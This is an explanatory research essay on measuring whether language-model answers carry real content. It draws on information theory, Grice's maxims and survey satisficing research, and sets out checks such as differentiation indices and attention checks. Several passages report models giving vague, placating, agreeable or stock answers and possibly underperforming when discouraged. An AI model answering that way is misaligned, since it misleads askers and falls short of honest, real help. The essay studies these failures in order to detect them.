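# Detecting fluent but contentless answers from language models

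## What makes an answer contentless

A contentless answer is fluent and on topic but tells the asker little beyond what they could have assumed from the question. People give such answers in interviews and reference letters. Language models give them too, and readers can easily miss them because the grammar and subject are right. Detecting a contentless answer requires measuring what it adds to the asker's knowledge, separately from whether it is true or well written. Survey researchers have studied a human version of the problem since the 1980s under the name satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of working to find the best one.

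Suppose someone asks how to keep a bunch of basil fresh. One answer is, "Stand the stems in water, cover the leaves loosely with a bag and keep them out of the fridge, where the cold turns basil black." Another is, "Basil is a delicate herb, so store it carefully, choose conditions that suit it and check the leaves often to keep them fresh for longer." Both are 25 words long and about storing basil. After reading the first, the person knows what to do and may have been saved from putting the basil in the fridge. The second leaves them no better informed, because they already meant to store the basil carefully and were asking which conditions suit it.

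A rough test for contentless advice is to negate it and ask whether anyone might have believed the result. "Keep basil out of the fridge" passes because plenty of people believe that basil belongs there, while "store basil in conditions that suit it" fails because nobody believes the opposite.

### Content as excluded possibilities

The negation test has a formal counterpart in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), which defines the content of a statement by the possibilities it rules out. Its running example is a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no facts and 64 possible results. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is true in 4 of the 64 and excludes the other 60. The sentence "a is female or old, or b is male or old, or c is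 male or young" excludes only one. It is about as weak as a sentence can be without being true in every case, as "a is male or a is not male" is.

A statement's content can be measured in two ways. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone has checked, that the statement is true. If all cases are equally likely, *p* is the share of cases in which the statement is true. The content measure is 1 − *p*. The information measure is log₂(1/*p*), in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

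Suppose storing the basil involves three choices: in water or dry, covered or uncovered, and in the fridge or out of it. Suppose also that the asker thinks the eight possible methods are equally likely to be the best.

| Answer | Methods left open | Content (1 − *p*) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| In water, covered, out of the fridge | 1 of 8 | 7/8 | 3 bits |
| Anything but dry, uncovered and out of the fridge | 7 of 8 | 1/8 | about 0.19 bits |
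| Store it carefully in suitable conditions | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 bits |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each fits a different intuition. If a person learns three independent yes-or-no facts in a row, the content measure increases by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, as though later facts were worth less. The information measure increases by one bit each time. But bits add up this way only when the sentences are independent. In one of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's examples, two statements each cut 64 possibilities to 32, for one bit apiece, and together they leave only one possibility, for six bits. A sentence that repeats an earlier one adds nothing. Scoring an answer's sentences separately and summing the scores can therefore understate or overstate the answer's total information.

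The relative form of the measure matters most for answers to questions. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the information in one statement relative to another as what the first adds to the second. The second statement is often a record of everything the receiver already knows. An asker who knows that basil keeps badly in the fridge has only four methods left to choose from, so the specific answer gives them two bits instead of three. If their prior knowledge implies the answer, it gives them zero bits. The definition of a contentless answer uses this relative measure, with the question and its obvious assumptions as the prior knowledge.

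The theory is hard to apply in practice. Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with tiny artificial languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) points out that the possibilities in English are infinite, so nobody can list and count them. The theory also measures information for an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. Under the theory, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, although a child who asked for the product has learned something. A self-contradictory statement gets the highest score because it excludes every case. Detectors use the theory's definition of information but have to estimate the quantity by other means.

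### Bearing on the question

An answer can be specific, meaning narrow and checkable, without being informative. An answer is informative to the extent that it narrows down what may be true about the matter asked. "Basil belongs to the mint family" is specific, but it is useless to someone asking how to store a wilting bunch. In the terms of the calculation, it leaves all eight storage methods open.

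The usual account of this requirement comes from the philosopher of language Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to contribute what their shared purpose requires, and divided this expectation into maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the current purposes require, and no more. They should also be relevant (Relation), say what is true and supported by adequate evidence (Quality), and be clear and brief (Manner). Grice illustrates Quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects to be handed four, not two or six. How much is enough thus depends on the purpose. If someone asks where a friend lives, "In France" is a full answer if they are working out the postage on a letter, but not if they are driving there.

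A contentless answer breaks Grice's maxim of Quantity, which calls for enough information, while appearing to keep his maxim of Relation, which calls for relevance. Grice's best-known example is a testimonial for a philosophy job in which the writer praises only the candidate's command of English and regular attendance at tutorials. Both remarks have content, but neither bears on whether the candidate can do philosophy. Because the writer taught the candidate and knows that the reader wants more, the reader takes the omission as deliberate and concludes that the writer thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy.

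A reader can infer a hidden message from a vague answer only if the writer could have said more. Readers usually cannot assume this of a language model, whose vague answers may come from missing knowledge or from habits acquired in training, and rarely carry a hidden message.

Grice found questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult", and later theorists have tried to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes an argument by Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber that the maxims follow from more general principles in a theory of relevance. On any such account, a detector has to consider the question as well as the answer.

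### False answers, refusals, padding and honest uncertainty

Whether an answer is false is a separate question from whether it is empty. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that a false sentence can be highly informative in their sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more informative, and a caterer who relied on it would make only one meal too many. Some evaluations of language models therefore score the two properties separately. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), a paper on reducing false output, reports the percentage of truthful answers, the percentage of informative answers and the product of the two. The product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two properties are statistically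 independent. A borderline case would be "Basil is delicate, so store it carefully, ideally in the fridge." Most of the sentence is empty, but the last phrase excludes half the storage methods, including the right one, so the answer is false and has one bit of content.

An open refusal gives no information about the matter either, but the asker knows the question hasn't been answered and can try elsewhere. Grice calls this opting out. Researchers who study evasive politicians make a similar distinction. SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing, had a 2026 task on classifying answers from US presidential interviews. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the task classes declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification as "clear non-reply". It classes answers that are too general as "ambivalent", along with dodging and deflection. *CLaC at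 SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) uses definitions in which a general answer "lacks the requested specificity", while dodging ignores the question altogether.

*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reproduces a real example of a general answer. In June 2006 an interviewer asked whether there was a specific target for reducing the violence, and the reply was "Enough for the Government to succeed." The reply sounds direct, but it rules out only targets at which the government would fail, and nobody would have proposed one of those.

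Soft refusals are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks which of two painkillers to take and gets this answer: "The right choice depends on many personal factors, and a pharmacist can advise you." The answer contains no specific factors and no admission that anything is being withheld, though the referral to a pharmacist is slightly useful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, says that Claude should be open about any way it is not helping. It describes deliberately vague answers given to placate people or avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". That judgement depends on motive, which a detector cannot determine from the text. The definition of a contentless answer does not include motive, and the painkiller answer very nearly meets that definition.

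Padding is excess length around real content. It violates Grice's maxim of Manner and the half of his maxim of Quantity that forbids saying too much, though Grice suspected that saying too much might be more a waste of time than a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbosity from vagueness, which it describes as many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, its specific answer begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." Its vague answer reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Cutting words would not fix the vague answer, because it is already short.

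Their example of verbosity is a borderline case. It pads a plain sentence about heart health, muscles and stress with heavy phrasing, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and a figure of 30 minutes a day, which the plain version does not. A reader who finds these details learns more from the longer answer.

Honest uncertainty is the hardest of the four to distinguish from emptiness, because the wording can be identical. In another of Grice's examples, a traveller planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less informative than the traveller needs, but the speaker does not know the town, and naming one would break the maxim of Quality. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, put precise answers, vague answers and refusals on a single scale. They treat a claim as committing the speaker to a set of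 possible worlds, which is small for a precise claim, larger for a vaguer one, and includes every world for a refusal. If a model is uncertain whether Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020, "2019 or 2020" accurately reports that uncertainty.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, call this step from a specific claim to a general one a "Gricean retreat". One of their examples is the birthplace of Allan Peiper, an Australian cyclist born in Victoria. A speaker who is unsure of the state could retreat to "Australia", then to "a region in his country", and finally to "his birthplace". All three answers are true, but the last is a tautology. "Australia" is a borderline case because it excludes most of the world for someone who knows only Peiper's name, but almost nothing for someone whose question already called him an Australian.

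The honest answer differs in that the asker can tell where the speaker's knowledge stops. Grice's traveller works this out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. A model's reader has less reason to assume this, so an explicit "I don't know which town" is more useful coming from a model. Hedges, words such as "may" or "possibly" that weaken a claim, are by themselves poor evidence that an answer is contentless, since a speaker can use them to report real doubt or to avoid commitment. Jiang and colleagues give the example "Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles", which has content even though it is hedged and, if size means population, wrong.

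### Preference training, reward models and model judges

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then commonly train it further on preferences. In the basic procedure the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a question and one answer and returns a number. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the standard formula that links these numbers to choices:

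P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(score 1 − score 2), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

People are predicted to split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and to choose an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring answers. People need not do all the ranking. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses.

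A model judge does a related job without special training. It is an ordinary language model prompted to rate an answer or choose between two, and researchers use it mostly to evaluate finished models. The prompt can be very specific. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) turned Grice's maxims into four yes-or-no questions for a judge, including whether a response gives adequate information and whether it stays relevant to the original post. They note that the maxims, used this way, do not test factual correctness.

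A reward model combines content, accuracy, tone and length into a single score, so a developer cannot tell from a high score which of these qualities raised it.

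## Why survey respondents give good-enough answers, and whether models do

A ticked box on a survey looks the same whether the respondent weighed the question or took the first option that seemed acceptable. Researchers often explain careless answers as satisficing, an idea they took from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant to a choice, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon thought real people lack the information and computing power for this. They stop at an option that is good enough. He soon afterwards called this behaviour satisficing.

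Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to survey interviews. An interviewer may ask people to count their visits to the doctor over a year, give considered opinions on a series of political controversies, or rate their satisfaction with life on a scale. This is hard work for little reward. Krosnick and Alwin supposed that many respondents start out willing, grow tired or bored, and from then on give answers that are only good enough.

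### Four steps and how respondents cut them short

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe four steps in answering an attitude question. Asked how important it is for a child to be neat and clean, a respondent has to understand what "neat" covers, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine them into a judgement, and report it by choosing an option such as "fairly important".

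*Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, people retrieve and combine information, but incompletely or with a bias. In strong satisficing, they skip both steps. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), a review of 141 articles, lists the behaviours that Krosnick assigned to each degree. Weak satisficers take the first acceptable option or agree with whatever the question asserts (acquiescence). Strong satisficers say "don't know", endorse the status quo, pick at random, or give the same rating to items that call for different ones (nondifferentiation).

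Judging only by the output, the empty advice about storing basil looks like strong satisficing. Understanding the question and reporting an answer went well enough, but nothing in the advice required retrieving any information about basil.

Krosnick named three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. As Roberts and colleagues reproduce it, the formula is:

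p(satisficing) = *a*₁ × difficulty / (*a*₂ × ability × *a*₃ × motivation)

The *a*s are weights. The formula shows roughly how the conditions combine, but it can't give an actual probability because the ratio can exceed 1. The main point is that the conditions multiply. If ability, motivation and the weights all start at 1, halving motivation raises the ratio from 1 to 2 on a question of difficulty 1, and from 4 to 8 on a question of difficulty 4. Boredom should therefore increase the likelihood of a good-enough answer most when the question is hard.

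### The evidence from surveys

Krosnick and Alwin tested the idea on the 1980 General Social Survey, which used in-person interviews with 1,468 American adults. A random third rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, including honesty, good manners and self-control, on a five-point scale. Since all 13 are desirable, Krosnick and Alwin expected satisficers to rate them all near the top. They measured differentiation by the variance of each person's ratings. Of 468 respondents, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

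Krosnick and Alwin used education as a proxy for ability and found, as predicted, that more educated respondents differentiated more in their ratings. Education correlated with the variance of the ratings at 0.25, and the average variance rose from 0.32 among people who had not finished high school to 0.63 among college graduates. Contrary to the prediction about motivation, parents differentiated no more than people without children, and slightly less on an alternative measure, though they were expected to care more about the topic. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that being a parent might be too crude a measure of interest, or that interest might not matter.

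Krosnick and Alwin also showed that satisficing could change a study's conclusions. When people rank such qualities, those who value self-direction tend to value conformity less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12, but it moved to −0.47 as they removed the people who differentiated least. Some of that shift may come from the selection itself, because anyone who rates everything alike makes the correlation less negative, whether they are careless or sincerely believe that all 13 qualities matter equally. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that they could not separate low effort from real similarity in people's preferences.

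Later researchers had better measures of ability and motivation. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and survey satisficing*, treated personality as part of motivation. They compared respondents' scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness with their tendency to straightline (give one answer all the way down a grid), choose midpoints and say "don't know". They used both face-to-face and self-completed surveys, and both random and non-random samples. People who scored high on the two traits were less likely to be in the top tenth for straightlining or for midpoints. The results for "don't know" were weaker, and significant only for conscientiousness in the non-random sample. Cognitive ability, which they tested directly instead of using education as the usual proxy, had large effects on all three behaviours. But personality scores also come from questionnaires, so careless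 answering can distort both sides of the comparison.

Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether repetition changes satisficing. They surveyed members of a German online panel up to six times between October 2020 and December 2021, 1,294 of them monthly and 1,295 about every three months. Some answered the same target questions every time, and others answered them only in the last wave. In each wave, respondents randomly received one of two versions of a question. Differences between the answers to the two versions showed how many respondents were choosing the first option, agreeing by default or saying "don't know".

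Satisficing appeared in all six waves and changed the distribution of answers by 15% or more, but it did not increase or decrease over time. Boredom should have increased it and familiarity with the questions should have reduced it, so the two may have cancelled out. Between 36% and 47% of respondents also dropped out before the end, and they may have been the least motivated. Ability and motivation did not affect the change over time, but this is only weak evidence against Krosnick's conditions because the level of satisficing stayed the same.

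The literature supports the separate conditions more strongly than the formula. Of the articles Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 74% of those that examined difficulty reported a significant effect, as did 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. Only half of the 64 articles that could have tested for combined effects reported any. The review's counts also show that support varies by behaviour, though a single article could report effects in both directions.

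| Behaviour | Articles | With effects as predicted | With opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring first or last options | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Nondifferentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |

Of the behaviours studied, nondifferentiation most resembles a model giving one stock answer to different questions, and the evidence on whether it fits satisficing theory is the most evenly divided. Journals are also less likely to publish null results, so the full evidence is probably less favourable to the theory than the published studies suggest. Roberts and colleagues add that researchers who found no effect usually concluded that their respondents had not satisficed, and did not question the theory.

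### Response biases in models

Researchers have asked language models survey questions for several years, mostly to learn whether models could replace human respondents. Their results also show whether models have the same biases as people.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and many small ones chose it almost regardless of the question. The researchers then averaged over different orderings of the options, so that each answer carried each letter equally often. Models that had only learned to predict text then assigned nearly equal probability to every answer, even though people's answers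 to some of the questions are very lopsided.

Uniform answers look like Krosnick's random picking. But a model that always answered A would also appear perfectly uniform after the averaging, so the result does not distinguish guessing from always choosing the same letter. Either way, the content of the options had little influence. People tend to favour options near the top of a written list, whereas the models favoured the letter A even when it moved elsewhere in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite concurrent work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who also found that models' response biases were generally unlike people's.

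Newer models showed a different bias, toward the last option in the list. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, altered the wording or options of 62 World Values Survey questions. They asked each of nine models every version 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in all. When they reversed the options, every model chose the original first option more often now that it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold. People tend to prefer late options when a survey is read aloud, but these models received text. The shift from favoring a letter to favoring the end of the list suggests that the prompt's format matters a great deal.

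Acquiescence is harder to measure, since the wording of a question can itself push people to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the human effect at about 10% and criticises the items Tjuatja and colleagues used, because phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" themselves influence people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a cleaner measure, averaging answers to statements worded in opposite directions so that the respondent's actual traits cancel out and only a general tendency to agree remains. Across 37 recent models, the average was 0.24 human standard deviations above the human sample. Of these models, 29 scored higher than the human sample, but scores ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. Because the average is small and the spread is wide, the tendency looks more like a result of differences in training than a weakness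 that all models share.

Other oddities have little to do with saving effort. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* describes research in which models taking personality surveys showed a version of social desirability bias, the human tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A flattering answer takes no less work than an unflattering one. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had 18 models predict people's answers to a US election survey and found severe sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Satisficing could cause that sensitivity, but so could learning slightly different associations for different phrases.

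### Difficulty, ability and motivation in a model

Similar biases could have different causes, so a better test is whether Krosnick's conditions produce them in models. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) makes the most direct proposal for applying the theory to models, which social scientists often use as annotators to sort large numbers of texts into categories. It suggests treating these annotators as respondents who may be satisficing, and using survey researchers' checks to detect it.

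Li asked three sizes of the Llama 3.1 model to label the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. When Li reordered the options or reversed the question, about 5% to 25% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the type of change.

The counterpart of a difficult survey question here is a text that is hard to classify. Labels changed most often for the "interesting hypothesis" papers, which Li describes as rarer and more conceptually demanding. The effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate, because experts had put 79% of the papers under "new finding", and a model that used this label by default would look stable on most papers, however hard they were to classify. Stability was also a poor sign of care in the rare category, where in some set-ups the papers whose labels changed were labelled more accurately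 than those whose labels stayed the same.

The natural counterpart to a respondent's ability is a model's size or general competence, and the evidence fits this comparison best. Li's smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, while the largest, with 405 billion, changed a little over 5% on average. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to more than half of the altered questions. The smallest Llama did so less than 5% of the time.

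Satisficing, however, implies that the respondent could have done better. A person with little education can usually answer a survey question well by working harder, but according to the theory, some choose not to. A small model that loses track of a reversed question may be unable to answer it. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. It can do more computation by writing out its reasoning first, but it has little effort to save when it answers with a single letter.

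Motivation is the hardest condition to apply to models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for it only in behaviour, without claiming that models have inner experience. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,305 small tasks, some with a short prefix meant to raise or lower motivation. Some prefixes offered a $1,000 reward or threatened a loss, and others described the task as meaningless or futile. A language model then scored each response for effort and several kinds of quality.

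The discouraging prefixes reduced effort scores, overall performance and length in all the models. The encouraging ones had mixed effects, though the threat of losing money consistently produced longer responses. This is the closest thing to evidence that models can do better on a task than they do, and that the framing of the request makes the difference. A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions, as developers train them to do. The futility prefix includes the statement that "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to write a poor answer. The effort scores came from reading the finished text, so a short and careless response would get a low score whatever the cause.

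Two of the theory's predictions fail for models. Krosnick and Alwin expected more satisficing late in an interview, when people are tired. A model does not tire, so if its answers got worse over a long questionnaire, the cause would have to be something else, such as the earlier answers in its prompt. The theory also predicts that people will save effort, which usually makes their answers shorter. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) points out that training on human preferences makes models' answers longer, because models learn that long, broad answers seem more helpful. A padded, contentless answer takes more computation than a brief, useful one. A model's habits follow the reward it received in training, which is the nearest counterpart of a respondent's motivation but acts before anyone asks the question.

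### An explanation or a source of tests

One argument for satisficing as an explanation is that it makes a prediction that ignorance does not. If a model has the knowledge but gave only a good-enough answer, a better prompt or a different training reward should recover the missing content, whereas no change of framing will help if it lacks the knowledge. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on performance may reflect too little effort rather than too little capability. This distinction can help developers decide whether to add knowledge or change incentives.

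A model could also have learned human shortcuts from human writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 reproduced several well-known biases in judgement, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The paper suggests that language alone may be rich enough to produce such effects, but also that in people they may really come from a wish to reduce effort, which language only triggers. If so, a model would reproduce the results of satisficing without trying to save effort.

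Li's work contains a mechanical explanation for order effects. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, so what it computes about each option can draw on earlier options but not later ones. This explains why moving an option changes the answer, and it would apply even if the model were making its full effort.

Present evidence better supports using the theory only as a source of tests. Even in people, as Roberts and colleagues note, very few studies have measured satisficing directly, and most infer it from the response biases it is supposed to explain. Using the theory to explain models' answers would bring in the same weakness, along with a notion of saved effort that fits models badly. The tests do not depend on that explanation. If an answer changes when the options swap places, it did not rest on the content of the options alone, whether the cause is boredom,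 architecture or training.

But the tests were developed for closed questions, and contentless answers are mostly free text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that models' multiple-choice answers do not always match their free-text answers. A model may therefore pass every test on its multiple-choice answers and still write contentless free text.

An experiment could make the explanation more credible. Researchers would ask models of varying ability open questions of varying difficulty, vary the incentive without hinting that a poor answer is acceptable, and measure how much the asker learns from each answer. Krosnick's formula predicts that lower motivation will reduce content most when the question is hard and the model is weak. If models had simply learned in training to be vague, their answers to easy questions would suffer too, even when the same model can answer those questions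 precisely if asked for specifics.

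## Checks borrowed from surveys

Survey researchers usually identify careless respondents by looking for patterns across many answers, or by adding questions just to test attention, rather than by judging a single answer. A tester can do the same with a language model, and more cheaply. Researchers have already tried some of the checks below on models. The evidence for those marked as proposals comes from people.

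| Check | What the tester does with a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nondifferentiation | Asks questions that call for different answers and counts how often the model gives the same one | Tested on models |
| Attention checks | Plants an instruction, or a detail that should change the answer | Models pass the survey version; the planted detail is a proposal |
| Reordering and rewording | Asks the same question in another form | Tested on models, mostly with closed questions |
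| Excess "don't know" answers | Counts non-answers to questions the model can answer | Proposal |
| Follow-up questions | Asks for one concrete detail | Proposal |
| Response time adjusted for difficulty | Compares the amount of reasoning text on easy and hard questions | Proposal |

### The same answer to different questions

Nondifferentiation is easiest to see in a grid, where a respondent rates many items on one scale. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, counted students as straightlining only if they gave the same rating to every item in a grid of at least five. By this strict rule, 4% of the students in one survey and 19% in the other straightlined at least one grid.

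Looser measures also count people who vary their ratings a little, but the measures don't always give the same result. *Straightlining* compares five measures in mail and web surveys. Less educated respondents generally straightlined more, as earlier researchers had found, but the standard deviation of the ratings did not show this.

Another of the five, scale point variation, suits text because it needs only categories, not numbers. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in category *i*, the differentiation index is:

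D = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

The index is the chance that two ratings drawn at random belong to different categories, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. Ten identical ratings give 1 − 1² = 0. Five ratings of one kind and five of another give 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

Suppose ten people each ask a model about a different problem with a colleague, such as one who takes credit for other people's work, one who has stopped answering emails, or one who keeps removing the safety guard from a saw. A tester then sorts the ten answers by their main recommendation.

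| Main recommendation | Answers | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Have an open conversation with the colleague | 7 | 0.49 |
| Keep a written record | 2 | 0.04 |
| Tell a manager | 1 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.54, so D is 0.46. That number means little on its own, since some sets of questions deserve similar answers. If an experienced personnel officer's answers to the same ten people fall into groups of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the officer's D is 0.76, and the gap suggests the model is giving stock advice.

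The result depends on how finely the tester sorts the answers. Splitting the seven conversations into four private ones and three with a mediator raises D to 0.70, although the answers are the same. The tester should fix the categories before reading the answers and use the same ones for the model and the person. A high index also doesn't prove that the answers have content. Ten different empty recommendations, such as "set clear boundaries" and "reflect on your priorities", would score 0.9, the highest value possible for ten answers.

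Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, ran a large test of this kind on models. They took 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit and had a model sort the replies into five styles: supportive, constructively challenging, neutrally practical, comforting in a way that bypasses the person's own judgement, and harsh without offering a way forward. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were supportive, compared with 46.2% of human replies. This gives the models a differentiation index between about 0.004 and 0.16. Using other models as judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction. However, the categories describe style, so a supportive reply can still contain specific advice.

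A test on business strategy comes closer to checking content. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had models choose between two strategies, such as automating jobs or using technology to support workers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, which usually clustered around the same choice whatever the scenario. Rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons often made no difference. A company learns nothing about its own case from a definite-sounding recommendation, such as favouring long-term growth, if the model would have given any other company the same one.

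A simpler measure, which needs no sorting, is how much the use of certain words varies across topics. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) had four models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-4.1-nano, advise on 11,565 relationship posts, and counted therapy words such as "boundaries" and "healing". The coefficient of variation across topics (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for the community's top-rated replies. The models used therapy words on all topics, including those where people seldom did.

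A check for nondifferentiation wrongly flags good answers when the same answer is right every time. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, showed that in many common survey formats, improving the questions can increase straightlining. If ten items measure one attitude well, a careful person who holds it should answer them alike. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found something similar when it gave models the roles of people from different backgrounds. Their stated preferences varied with the role, but GPT-5's answers to demanding problems showed no detectable difference. This uniformity is a failure if the goal is to imitate people, but an assistant should give everyone the same solution to the same problem.

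More variety can also make answers worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate human advice, its styles became as varied as people's. But 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each model trained this way above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons. Many of the new challenging replies were merely cynical. A developer who used the index as a training target could therefore get varied answers that help people less.

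### Attention checks

The most common attention check is an instruction hidden among ordinary items. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism*, the last line of a ten-item grid was an instruction to select "not likely", and 13% of 1,946 people did not. Other checks use absurd statements. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* asked people whether they could teleport and whether they occasionally ate cement, and counted any answer other than disagreement as careless. Such checks detect something real, since people who fail them also tend to rush and to straightline (give the same answer to every item).

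Easy checks miss people who are only slightly careless, meaning they read but not closely. Hernandez and colleagues found that 3% to 9% of respondents in each sample did well on easy checks but badly on ones that required reading long blocks of instructions.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials, so passing such a check is weak evidence of a model's effort.

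A harder version would add a fact that ought to change the advice. The person with the basil might say that all of it is going into a sauce in ten minutes. The tester asks the question with and without this sentence and compares the recommendations. An answer that still explains how to keep the leaves fresh for a week has not used the detail. The check can wrongly flag a good answer if the detail matters less than the tester thinks. An empty answer can also repeat the detail without using it, as in "Since you're cooking soon, choose storage that suits your plans," so the tester has to check that the recommendation itself changed.

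### Reordered and reworded questions

When survey researchers give two versions of a question to random groups, any difference in the answers reveals a bias in the group but doesn't show which people have it. But a tester can give the same model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of the other, and see which individual answers changed.

Besides reordering and reversing questions for three Llama models, Li proposed a score that needs no reordering. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of *k* labels, and the tester rescales the probabilities of "yes" so that they add up to 1. The score is:

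R = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1/*k*))

R is zero when all labels are equally likely. With three labels, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an R of about 0.7, which Li treats as the threshold for high reliability. For a paper on health priorities in Oregon, the smallest model gave probabilities of 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337. Its R was almost exactly zero, so any label it chose would have been close to a guess. But R measures how firmly a model favours one label, so a model that confidently gives the same stock answer every time also scores high.

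A model may give different answers to the same question when asked twice. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three questionnaire items twice, with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of valid pairs. A tester should therefore repeat the original question before testing reworded versions. If 30% of answers change on repetition and 35% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only a small part of the change.

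Consistent answers can also mislead, because a model may look more consistent on familiar questions than it would on new ones. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) raises the possibility that models answer established questionnaires consistently because they recognise the wording. When the paper measured the same traits using the probabilities that models assigned to pieces of text, items meant to measure one trait varied almost as much as random groups of items.

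A model may also be consistently bland, which no consistency check would catch. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026) had a model answer two rating scales in the role of various people. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of how well a scale's items agree, stayed near 0.94, about the same as for people. But the model almost never chose the lowest rating, and reversing the order of the options raised its use to no more than 0.4%. When told that someone did not use a device at all, the model tended to answer "not really" instead of "not at all".

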